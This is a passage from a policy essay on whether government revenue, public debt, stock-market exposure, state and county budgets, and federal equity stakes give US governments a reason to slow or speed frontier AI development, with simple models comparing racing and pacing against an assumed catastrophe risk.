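where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 44 per cent of GDP at today's labour share of about 57 per cent. At a labour share of 21 per cent it is 19 per cent of GDP, barely more than the federal government now collects from all its taxes, and the tax rate on wages would have to be about 90 per cent.

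The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, considers it close to implausible that labour's share of income will fall far enough to reduce government revenue. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calculates that the share would have to fall from 57 to 52 per cent within a single year for revenue to drop below its starting level, and that growth would restore the loss a year later. For revenue to stay below that level for ten years, the share would have to fall to 21 per cent. Over the last 73 years it has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* adds that most of what labour lost went to housing and the self-employed, and hardly any to machines.

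This is a good reply to anyone who expects federal revenue to collapse soon. It is a weaker reply to Korinek and Lockwood, because they are writing about machines that can do nearly all valuable work, and the last 73 years are a poor guide to that. ITIF also sets an easy test. It assumes the economy grows by a little over 4 per cent a year, including inflation, so revenue could pass the test by staying level in dollars, even though it would buy less every year. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal spending to rise by more than half between 2026 and 2036.

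Suppose instead that the labour share fell by 10 points by 2036. ITIF would not count this as erosion. If wages were taxed at 17 per cent, ITIF's average rate, the Treasury would collect about $790 billion less that year than if the share had held steady. That figure follows ITIF in assuming that income which moves from wages to capital is not taxed, which is too pessimistic. If that income were taxed at 15 per cent, the rate Dynan and colleagues use for profits from AI, the loss would be only about $95 billion. The loss therefore depends much more on whether Congress taxes capital income than on how many jobs AI takes.

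Other rich countries have a little more protection than the United States. According to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, income tax and social security contributions each supply only about a quarter of tax revenue across the OECD. Most of these countries also have a large value-added tax. The US federal government has no general consumption tax, so it would have to create one during the upheaval.

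People who lose their jobs also need support. Dynan and colleagues consider one scenario in which AI leaves 3 million people out of work at any one time, and another in which about 10 million jobs are permanently lost. In the United States, unemployment insurance typically pays half of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks.

| Entry | Assumption | Rough effect on the federal budget in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
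| Tax on gains in AI shares | $1.5 trillion gain, taxed at 9 per cent over ten years | +$14 billion |
| Tax on wider growth | economy 5 per cent larger | +$415 billion |
| Interest on the debt | rates half a point higher, all debt refinanced | −$280 billion |
| Wages that turn into profits | labour share 10 points lower, profits taxed at 15 per cent or not at all | −$95 billion to −$790 billion |
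| Unemployment insurance | 3 million people who earned $60,000 | −$45 billion |
| Basic income | $1,000 a month for 10 million people | −$120 billion |

The rows come from different scenarios, so they do not add up to a forecast. But the gains and losses are of similar size, so a finance minister could reasonably expect either a net gain or a net loss. Even very fast growth helps the budget less if all the gains go to profits. In Dynan and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI adds one point to annual productivity growth and all the new income goes to owners of capital. Debt ends up 49 points lower, no better than with half the growth split between wages and profits. If workers in the top fifth had shared in the gains, debt would have been 94 points lower.

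### Olson's encompassing interest

A treasury's position differs most from a company's in a catastrophe, which the table leaves out. The economist Mancur Olson used bandits to explain the difference in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and takes a regular share of people's income gains more by leaving them enough to plant and invest. He will even pay for order and irrigation, because he gets part of the extra harvest. A ruler who taxes the whole economy has what Olson called an encompassing interest, because he bears part of any harm to it.

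A national budget receives only part of what the country gains from frontier AI and bears only part of what it loses. A ruler who takes a third of all income gets a third of the benefit from a public project but pays the full cost, so he stops spending when the last dollar adds three dollars to national income. The US federal government takes about 17 per cent of national income. If officials cared only about the budget, they would spend a dollar on preventing harm only when it saved the country almost six dollars.

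A company has an even smaller stake in other people's losses. If a disaster cost Americans $50 trillion in income over the years, the Treasury would lose about $8.6 trillion in revenue, nearly six times what Anthropic's shareholders could lose. The Treasury would also have to pay for the rescue. Reuters attributes the $2.77 trillion deficit in fiscal 2021 to pandemic relief.

An encompassing interest covers only the taxpayers among those who might be hurt. Damage abroad costs the Treasury little, and the death of a pensioner saves it money. Elected officials have reasons to care about pensioners, but not fiscal ones.

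### Adding a treasury to the racing model

The following analysis of how much more careful this would make a government extends Fudenberg and Koh's model. They model two profit-seeking firms and no government, so the conclusions about governments are not theirs.

Replace the two firms' separate choices with those of a single decision-maker who sets the speed for both and cares only about public revenue. It receives a share τ of AI profit. It also has other income, S, which begins at the same size as the whole of AI profit, does not grow, and stops for good if there is a disaster. The other numbers are those of the earlier example: income is discounted at 10 per cent a year, and AI profit grows by 6 per cent a year if the firms race and 3 per cent if they pace. Then

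value of pacing = τ / 0.07 + S / 0.10

value of racing = τ / (0.04 + λ) + S / (0.10 + λ)

where λ is the hazard rate. With τ at 0.2 and S at 1, pacing is worth 2.86 + 10, or 12.86. At a hazard of 1 per cent a year, racing is worth 4.00 + 9.09, or 13.09, so the treasury still prefers to race. At 2 per cent, racing is worth only 11.67. The two options are equal at a hazard of about 1.15 per cent, whereas the firms preferred pacing only from 3 per cent.

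If the treasury took all the profit, with τ at 1, the threshold would rise to about 2.2 per cent. Pacing would then be worth 14.29 + 10, or 24.29, and racing at 2.2 per cent would be worth 16.13 + 8.20, or 24.33. The larger the treasury's share of AI profit, the more it thinks like the firms. But it has one advantage over them at any share: since it controls both firms, it cannot get stuck in a race that neither of them wants. (Governments that compete with each other can.)

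Setting S equal to AI profit understates how much other income the United States has. Federal revenue is about 17 times the US profits of the four companies that Gardner examined. Assuming that AI has no effect on other income errs in the opposite direction, since growth from AI would raise that income too. The next table varies both the amount of other income and AI's effect on it, with τ at 0.2 and pacing set to bring half as much extra growth as racing.

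| Other income, as a multiple of AI profit | Racing adds nothing to its growth | Racing adds 0.5 points a year | Racing adds 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15% | 1.25% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.55% |

*Hazard per year above which the treasury prefers pacing*

The bottom row is closer to the US position. If AI adds half a point to growth, as in the milder scenarios of Dynan and colleagues, a treasury with ten times as much other income would want to slow down at a hazard of 0.4 per cent a year, well below the 1 per cent that Hubinger's estimate implies. If AI transforms the whole economy, the treasury is willing to race at 1 per cent because it has much more to gain.

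Displaced wages, however, give a treasury quite a strong incentive to pace AI development rather than race. If racing made the treasury's other income shrink by 1 per cent a year and pacing by half that, a treasury with ten times as much other income would choose to pace even if there were no danger. A finance ministry would be in this position if it took Korinek and Lockwood seriously and doubted that it could tax capital.

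The calculation treats every disaster as the end of all revenue, when most would only reduce it, and it leaves out benefit payments, relief and the value of people's lives. Nobody knows the hazard, and no treasury sets the speed of AI development. The discount rate of 10 per cent is far above the roughly 4 per cent at which the United States borrows. At 4 per cent, AI profit that grew by 6 per cent for ever would have infinite value, so the formulas would need a date when the growth ends.

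### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from people's welfare. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society may run it for as long as it likes and then switch it off, keeping what it has gained. It should carry on as long as

growth rate ÷ hazard rate > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption

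The left-hand side is ten, and Jones puts the right-hand side at about six for Americans today, so they should switch the AI on. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop using it.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, they run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and take a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value falls somewhat faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two, rather than one for logarithmic utility), they stop after four and a half years, about 57 per cent richer, and take a risk of about 4 per cent. At a hazard of 2 per cent a year, they never switch it on in either case. Jones also finds that people would accept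 far more risk if AI cured diseases, because they would then be risking lives to save lives.

A treasury that cared only about revenue would value a year of the country's existence at one year's revenue, so the right-hand side would be one instead of six. With growth at 10 per cent, it would accept a hazard of up to 10 per cent a year, while the people it taxes would refuse anything above about 1.7 per cent. Olson's ruler is more careful than a company when most of his income doesn't depend on AI, but he would be much less careful than his subjects if AI drove the whole economy. Voters who want a government to protect their lives therefore have to rely on something other than its budget incentives.

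### If AI becomes the main source of revenue

The treasury in these examples is cautious because it has much other income to protect. This could change if AI replaced most paid work and the government came to depend on taxing AI, because τ would rise and S would shrink. If half of AI profit went to the treasury and its other income fell to a tenth of AI profit, the threshold in the example would be 2.8 per cent, almost the same as the firms'.

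In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue more broadly that states and companies invest in people largely because they get rich from people's work. Once machines do that work, the incentive to educate and look after people disappears, as it has in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this argument to soldiers and officials in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that a government has less reason to listen to its citizens if it doesn't need them to pay taxes, fight or run its offices. Irwin and colleagues conclude that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to do so.

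Oil states offer some evidence on this, though Irwin and colleagues overstate it when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Venezuela is very poor, but Saudi Arabia and Oman use oil money to pay for schools, hospitals and many government jobs. Their citizens lack political power more than money. That fits the second half of the argument better than the first, because a state with rents can afford to be generous and does not need its citizens' consent.

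Researchers dispute whether oil causes this. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) found that states that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over a much longer period and found no such effect when they became more dependent on oil and minerals. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. This suggests that a country's institutions when the money arrives matter a great deal, which is mildly encouraging for the United States and less so for countries without elections.

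AI also differs from oil in ways that matter for restraint. An AI company can move its profits and some of its computers abroad to avoid tax, which an oilfield cannot do, so a state would have less control over this income. AI might also replace soldiers, whereas oil only helps pay for them. But members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, can gain from restraint by agreeing to pump less, because scarcity raises the price. A limit on new AI models could work similarly, since existing models would earn money for longer before better ones replaced them. A limit that covered every serious competitor might therefore be quite profitable for a treasury that taxed those earnings.

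The United States is far from depending on AI companies for its revenue. Saudi Arabia has recently drawn about three-fifths of its government revenue from oil, while the US federal government gets less than a tenth of its revenue from taxing the profits of all companies combined. Any effect of AI dependence on US willingness to restrict training is still in the future, so a restriction would disrupt the budget less now than after the tax base had come to rely on AI.

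### Debt and the next election

Olson saw that his argument weakens when a ruler expects to lose power soon, because that ruler has no interest in next year's harvest and behaves like a roving bandit again. A US president serves a four-year term. If the risk of disaster is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a term without one is 96 per cent.

Impatience alone does not make a treasury reckless, however. Raising the discount rate in the first version of the example from 10 to 20 per cent would lower the threshold from 1.15 to about 0.75 per cent, because AI profit needs many years to grow large and the danger starts at once. Short terms of office do harm when the rewards come before the danger. If stock prices and investment rise this year, but the serious danger begins only with models that companies build six years from now, an official who looks four years ahead sees the rewards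 and none of the danger. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect roughly this sequence.

Public debt makes the financial rewards of frontier AI harder to refuse. Rainey (2026), in *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*, quotes a budget watchdog's complaint that federal debt held by the public now exceeds the size of the economy and that interest costs more than defence. Reuters puts debt service in fiscal 2026 at $1.36 trillion, a quarter of all receipts. Voters dislike higher taxes and lower benefits, so rapid growth is the least painful way to ease the debt burden. In Dynan and colleagues' most favourable variant, with debt 94 points lower, the government would owe less relative to the economy in 30 years than it does today.

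Debt also reduces what a treasury has to lose. It has little reason to protect revenue that it would pay out as interest, because a disaster severe enough to end all revenue would end the interest payments too. If the treasury in the example counted only the three-quarters of its other income that is left after interest, its threshold would rise from 1.15 to about 1.35 per cent. This small change is probably less important than the political appeal of growth.

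Probably no one in Congress is weighing these things. Elmendorf told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of lawmakers grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending, although they were debating its safety. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) point out that Congress can pass a tax bill by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. They count this as an advantage of taxing AI, but it also means that a government short of money can claim a larger share of AI profits more easily than it can limit AI, and a larger share weakens its fiscal reason for a limit. In the example, raising τ from 20 to 50 per cent moves the treasury's threshold from 1.15 to about 1.8 per cent a year.

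## Growth, markets and local budgets as pressure on governments

The US Treasury collects little tax from AI companies, but if a restriction on them caused a slump, voters would blame the government that imposed it. Political economists described this kind of pressure in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly while trying to explain why elected left-wing governments so often gave up their programmes.

### Why governments protect investment

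Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, set out the idea in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison". *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises his argument that many reforms automatically bring a punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, employers would lay people off. Each would only be looking after its own business, without needing to organise or wish the government harm. Legislators expect this, so they rarely propose such reforms.

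Lindblom argued in an earlier book, *Politics and Markets* (1977), that a government can forbid a company to do something but cannot order it to invest, so it has to offer inducements, which gives business a privileged position in politics. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, gives the example of Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a car factory. Residents of the town next to the factory voted against an expansion in February 2024, and the local council approved a smaller version three months later.

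The sociologist Fred Block explained the mechanism in more detail in a 1977 essay, "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule", reprinted in *Revising state theory* (Block 1987). Whatever their politics, officials need a reasonable level of economic activity, because taxes and borrowing depend on it and because voters turn against governments during a slump. Private investors decide most of that activity, so together they hold what Block calls a veto. He thinks lobbying and campaign donations matter much less.

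The veto Block describes depends on business confidence, which is the sum of individual investors' judgements of the political and economic climate across the country. Block considers it a crude measure because investors take account of politics only where it might affect the market, and do not ask whether a government is serving their own long-term interests. An investor who sells shares because of a limit on AI is therefore judging the limit's effect on the share price, not whether it would prevent a disaster.

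Governments expanded regulation and welfare throughout the twentieth century, so investors do not have a complete veto. Block argues that pressure from workers forced those reforms through. Investors' confidence also matters less in emergencies. According to the introduction to *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, Jacobin's 2020 reprint of Block's essay, it takes exceptional circumstances to loosen the constraint. Block had wars, depressions and post-war reconstruction in mind. In February 1942, the US government stopped the production of civilian cars. The carmakers survived because the government filled their factories with military orders.

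### A tax and a ban

*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) tests the theory with a formal model. It finds the theory false in a static sense, because with the right taxes and transfers, governments can achieve almost any division of income between workers and owners while investment continues. But the theory holds when investors expect a tax that has not yet taken effect.

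Suppose a company has $100 of profit, which it can pay out to its owners now or invest at 10 per cent and pay out next year. The government taxes only the money paid out.

| Tax on money paid out | Owners get, if paid out now | Owners get, if invested for a year | Gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 | 10% |
| 40% in both years | $60 | $66 | 10% |
| 50% in both years | $50 | $55 | 10% |
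| 40% now, 50% expected next year | $60 | $55 | −8% |

A steady tax takes a large share of capital owners' income without making investment less attractive, but if they expect an increase, they withdraw their money before it starts. So a government that announces a higher tax on capital loses investment before it collects any extra revenue.

Przeworski and Wallerstein's reassuring result is about taxes, and much less of it carries over to a restriction on training. A tax can leave the company's choice unchanged by taking the same share of every outcome, but a ban removes the return on one investment, the next model, and no tax rate or deduction can restore it. The outcome then depends on whether the equipment has another use.

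Suppose an investor wants a return of 10 per cent and expects 20 per cent on $100 of AI chips if there is no ban. If a ban would cut the chips' value to $50, the investor will not buy them if the chance of a ban within the year is above about one in seven. If the chips could still serve customers under a ban and would be worth $90, the investor would accept a chance of up to one in three. This is a good argument for the kind of rule that Dean and Larsen propose, which keeps chips running but moves them from research to serving customers.

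Announcing a ban before it takes effect could reduce investment and speed up frontier development at the same time. A company that expects a ban in eighteen months has less reason to start a data centre that takes three years to build, but more reason to start a large training run before the deadline. A government could avoid this by applying the ban from the day it announces the bill.

Lindblom's distinction between forbidding and commanding also applies to AI investment. A government can forbid a training run, but it cannot order the same investors to put their money into housing or hospitals. Any recovery in growth therefore depends on those investors finding other projects worth funding.

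### How much growth and saving depends on AI

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the structural argument in November 2025. Citing a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth, he wrote on X: "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." Earlier that month he had ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies, arguing that if one frontier developer failed, others would take its place. These positions are consistent, because an official under structural pressure can be indifferent to any one company and still worry a great deal about how much they all invest in total.

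The figure of one half is much less certain than Sacks made it sound. Estimates for 2025 run from nearly all of US growth to nearly none of it:

- Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software supplied 92 per cent of growth in the first half of the year. Without it, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent.
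- Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the share of AI-related investment at about two-fifths over the first three quarters.
- Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said the contribution was basically zero, because the United States imports so much of the equipment.

Most of the disagreement is about what to count. A $30,000 chip from Taiwan adds $30,000 to both American investment and American imports, so on balance it adds nothing to GDP. Furman also warned against reading his number as a forecast of what would happen without AI. With less demand from data centres, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and other industries would have invested more. He guessed that this might have offset about half of the loss.

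Growth depends on the change in investment from one year to the next, which makes a boom hard for governments to end. Martin projects that AI capital spending will be 2.5 per cent of US GDP in 2027. A rise from 2 per cent would add half a percentage point to growth that year, before subtracting imports. If spending then stayed at 2.5 per cent, it would add nothing to growth, even though companies were building as much as before. If it fell by half, it would subtract 1.25 points. A restriction on training could therefore make the growth figures look worse even if it only caused spending to level off.

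By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Builders, utilities and lenders have made plans around this money, so they would have reason to object to limits on AI development.

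Households are exposed to AI mainly through share prices. According to J.P. Morgan, 30 AI-linked companies made up 44 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in autumn 2025. A pension fund with half its money in that index would have had 22 per cent of its money in those companies. Gita Gopinath, former second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion. She expected such a crash to cut US growth by about two percentage points, before counting any fall in investment.

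Nearly three in five American families own some shares, often through a pension account, but the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of the total value. Most voters would notice a fall in AI shares mainly if it cost them their jobs. The people who would lose large sums are also the most able to get officials' attention, so officials would face more pressure than the number of losers suggests.

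### The sell-off of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, two days after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, US shares lost roughly $3 trillion in value. AI shares had already been in trouble for weeks, so the election may not fully explain the fall. But Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported fears that the result could stall the building of data centres. Investors sold before any new official had taken office, which looks like Lindblom's automatic punishment.

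| Date (2026) | News | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown | Nasdaq down 147 points, little more than half a per cent |
| 29–30 October | Disappointing reports from Alphabet, Amazon and Intel | Alphabet down 13%, Intel down 29% |
| 4 November | First trading day after the election; oil falls by more than 8% | S&P 500 up 1.6%; Nvidia down 3% |
| 5 November | Asian markets have fallen overnight; oil rebounds | S&P 500 down 4.4%, Nasdaq down 5.5%; Nvidia down 9% |
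| 6 November | Trump defends data centres | Nasdaq up 1.1% |

The October falls had nothing to do with Congress. Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, describe slower growth in Google's search advertising, partly because of the company's own AI search, and a sharp fall in Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment. Interest rates had also risen in late summer, which hurt smaller companies that borrow to buy chips. By the time of the rout, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had lost at least half its value since 6 October, and only a small part of that loss came from its 12 per cent fall on 5 November. Mawson (2026), in *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*, quotes the fund manager State Street as saying that chip shares worldwide were already 20 per cent below their peak before the vote.

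The best evidence for a separate political effect comes from 4 November, just after the election result, when the overall market rose. *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that shares in the power company Vistra fell 14 per cent that day, and shares in Vertiv, which makes electrical and cooling equipment for data centres, fell 13 per cent. Shares in some of the largest technology companies, which pay for the data centres, rose. General pessimism about AI would have lowered the share prices of both groups. Investors seem to have expected fewer data centres to be built, which is bad for suppliers but could be good for companies that already own a lot of computing power and would now spend less.

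On 5 November the large companies fell too, but Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft lost only about 2 per cent each, while the chipmaker AMD lost about 15 per cent. That pattern is consistent with fear of limits on building, but also with an ordinary retreat from the riskiest shares. Asian markets and oil prices had also moved in the meantime, and earnings had been weak. No one can say how much of the $3 trillion was due to the election, but State Street's view that the vote accelerated a fall already under way is probably about right.

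The political fear had a real basis. Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and voters supported a restriction or ban in all but one. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had promised an immediate moratorium on new data centres. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data centre capacity the United States is expected to add in 2028.

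However, voters were objecting to electricity bills, water use and subsidies, and limiting data centre construction is not the same as restricting training. A company that can build only half as many data centres may still use them to train its next model and ration what it sells to customers. The nearest thing to a market test of slower frontier development came on 14 September, when the Nasdaq barely moved. Investors may have thought a slowdown would cost little, or they may have doubted that one would happen. The second explanation is more likely, since no government had proposed to enforce a slowdown.

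The direct damage to the economy from such a day is moderate. Economists have estimated that Americans spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If American households had owned all of the $3 trillion and never recovered it, they would have spent about $90 billion less a year, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. A government could survive that, but officials cannot know on the first day whether a fall will last a week or three years.

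Some investors were relaxed about slower building. Brian Levitt of the fund manager Invesco told clients that a more measured pace could make the AI boom healthier and more sustainable. If AI shares are too expensive, they will fall at some point anyway, so a limit that brings the fall forward does less damage than people would think from the headlines. Politicians still have a reason to avoid such limits, because a president who signed one a month before a crash would probably get all the blame, which would otherwise fall on investors and companies.

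### California's income tax

US states are more exposed to a crash than the national government because most of them cannot borrow to cover a shortfall in their everyday budgets. California is the most exposed to AI wealth because it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their employees, and it taxes capital gains and shares received as pay at the same high rates as wages.

California's income tax collections have grown at twice their usual rate for three fiscal years, according to *The 2027-28 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The office, which gives the legislature nonpartisan budget advice, attributes this to investment gains and stock pay among high-income people. It thinks the boom is probably a bubble. Its forecast already allows for some market weakness and shows a $2 billion deficit at the end of the 2027–28 fiscal year. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential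 AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports that the deficit would grow to $15 billion a year by 2028–29, or to $35 billion if share prices crashed during 2027.

The $20 billion difference is about a twelfth of the state's general fund, which pays for most schools, health care and prisons. Gabe Petek, who heads the office, said that closing even the smaller gap would mean scrapping essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20 or introducing a new tax bigger than the existing one on top earners.

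A company's stock market listing raises much less tax than a general rise in share prices. The office estimated that tax withheld from pay in connection with Anthropic's listing added about $1 billion in November 2026 (Sisney 2026, *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*). That was about 9 per cent of the month's income tax, but a state cannot count on a record listing every year. *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc 2026) explains why such windfalls can disappoint. Some companies now give staff shares that become taxable gradually, before any listing, and some let staff sell part of their holdings early in private sales. Founders can avoid selling by borrowing against their shares until they die.

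California came to depend on AI revenue through its spending decisions as much as through its tax system. In November 2025, the Legislative Analyst's Office warned in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025) that betting on AI exuberance was not safe, and projected an $18 billion deficit. Two months later, the governor's budget put the deficit at about $3 billion. The office (2026) explained that the governor's revenue estimate left out the risk of a downturn. Yu writes that the budget Gavin Newsom signed in June relied largely on AI revenue to delay major cuts to health care. Patients and hospitals now have a stake in AI share prices, and a governor who caused those prices to fall would have to make the cuts.

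The office recommends budgeting on a cautious forecast and putting any extra money into reserves or debt repayment. The advice is meant to protect services, but following it would also make AI easier to regulate, because a state that had saved its windfall could accept a fall in share prices without closing services.

California has still acted against the wishes of some who pay these taxes. In 2025 it passed an AI safety law that requires disclosure but does not restrict training. In November 2026, voters made the state's high tax rates on top earners permanent. Both fit Przeworski and Wallerstein's result fairly well, since a lasting and predictable tax need not drive investment away. Neither shows that the state would accept a rule that threatened the share prices.

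### Loudoun County's data centres

Loudoun County in northern Virginia depends on AI more directly than any large state does. It has the world's biggest concentration of data centres, which were due to bring in almost $900 million in tax in fiscal 2025, nearly as much as the county spends on running services other than schools. The money has allowed the county's elected supervisors to lower the tax rate on homes.

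Most of this revenue comes from a tax on the computers. In 2025 the rate was $4.15 for every $100 of assessed value. The county assesses equipment at half its original cost in the first year and lowers the assessment by a tenth of that cost each year after. A company that installs $1 billion of servers pays about $21 million in the first year, $17 million in the second and $4 million in the fifth, for a five-year total of about $62 million. The county therefore depends on companies continually replacing their machines. In fiscal 2021 they replaced fewer than expected, and the tax brought in about $60 million less than forecast.

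For years Loudoun's government was very accommodating, as Lindblom's theory would predict. Large areas of the county allowed data centres "by right", so a builder who met the standard rules needed no vote by the county supervisors. In March 2025 the supervisors ended this in response to residents' complaints about noise, power lines and the loss of land. Each new project now needs a public hearing and the supervisors' approval.

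The county could afford to do this because the rule applied only to new projects. Existing data centres stayed open, kept replacing their servers and continued to pay taxes. Scarcity may have made their sites more valuable. The residents who suffered from the buildings also elected the supervisors, who therefore faced organised opposition to new data centres. A national limit on new models could protect existing revenue in a similar way, but it would have less support from local residents, who can hear a data centre at night but can't directly perceive the danger from a training run.

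Loudoun's supervisors decide where a data centre stands and how loud it can be, so the case does not show that a government will restrict what happens inside the buildings. A company that fails to get approval can build in another county or state, so the national economy loses very little and frontier AI hardly slows.

### Tax holidays and sunk costs

The same freedom to build elsewhere lets companies make governments compete for data centres. More than 30 US states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, found in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten of them were each giving up more than $100 million a year. Texas expected its exemption to cost $130 million in fiscal 2025, then raised the estimate to $1 billion within two years. Virginia gave up $928 million in fiscal 2023, according to the state legislature's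 auditors.

The sales tax on $1 billion of servers in Loudoun would be about $60 million, so Virginia's exemption gives up almost exactly what the county collects on the same machines over five years. The auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment by exempted companies would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, so removing it might have left Virginia with neither tax. But if every state removed its exemption at once, most of the data centres would still have to be built somewhere. Much like the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each state does what it expects the others to do.

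Tax holidays weaken a government's fiscal reason to protect the industry, because a state that has given away most of the tax has less to lose from limiting the activity. Texas also has no personal income tax, so it gets almost nothing from the share gains that support California's budget. A moratorium would do little damage to the state's own accounts, though Texas would lose construction jobs and some local property tax. Officials who granted tax holidays may still not want to admit that the holidays were a mistake.

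A host government's bargaining position usually improves after a company has built there. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies. Before a foreign company opens a copper mine, it can choose among several countries, so governments offer low taxes to attract it. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it, so the host can raise taxes or change the rules without losing the mine. Many governments did this to mines and oilfields in the 1960s and 1970s.

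A data centre is only partly like a mine. Its building, land and grid connection stay in place, but its chips lose most of their value within a few years and the company has to replace them. If a county treats the company badly, it can let the old machines run down and install the next generation elsewhere. Loudoun's equipment tax revenue from that site would then fall by 20% in the second year and by 80% by the fifth. The host therefore has an advantage for perhaps two or three years after each purchase, until the company can again choose where to install new chips. A trained model is even easier to move, since a company can copy it to another country in hours unless the law prevents it.

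The US national government has more bargaining power than any county, because American companies cannot easily move $3 trillion of commitments abroad. But Vernon's bargain works less well for Washington, because if it stopped frontier training, many of the losses would fall on American pension savers, lenders and builders. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, by contrast, most of the losses fell on shareholders in the United States, who could not vote in Chile. As companies put more money into data centres, their threats to leave become less credible, but Americans also stand to lose more if the investment fails.

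## When the state owns shares or takes a cut of sales

A crash in AI shares hurts a government through its taxpayers and voters, and a government that owns some of those shares also loses its own money. A revenue share gives it a similar interest. This is a fixed cut of a company's sales, which the company often pays in return for permission to sell. The United States took large stakes in banks and carmakers to rescue them during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. Since 2025 it has been buying shares again, in industries it considers strategic, and has also arranged revenue shares. Some politicians and AI executives want it to own part of the frontier developers too.

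### Forty companies

The government's biggest stake is in Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 it bought 433 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, and became the largest shareholder. According to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. By November 2026 the government had stakes in 40 companies, in industries including critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy.

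No agency publishes an official list of the US government's stakes in companies (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). The best record is *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. It counts 39 deals worth $27.7 billion by the end of July. *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites the *Wall Street Journal* for a count of 43 deals worth about $30 billion by late October. Some of these deals are little more than outline terms.

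*The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the government's Intel shares came with no board seat and no right to inside information, and that the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government also dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to an earlier grant of $2.2 billion. This would be a very poor arrangement if the government ever wanted to restrain the company, because it gained a large interest in Intel's share price and gave up some of its leverage.

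The U.S. government made a very different deal with U.S. Steel, which needed approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. The government took a "golden share", which lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions but pays no dividend.

### Proposals for a stake in AI developers

*OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI first suggested a public stake to the White House more than a year before the talks became widely known. In the version the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026, every leading US developer would put 5 per cent of its shares into a common fund. According to The Decoder, the model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend.

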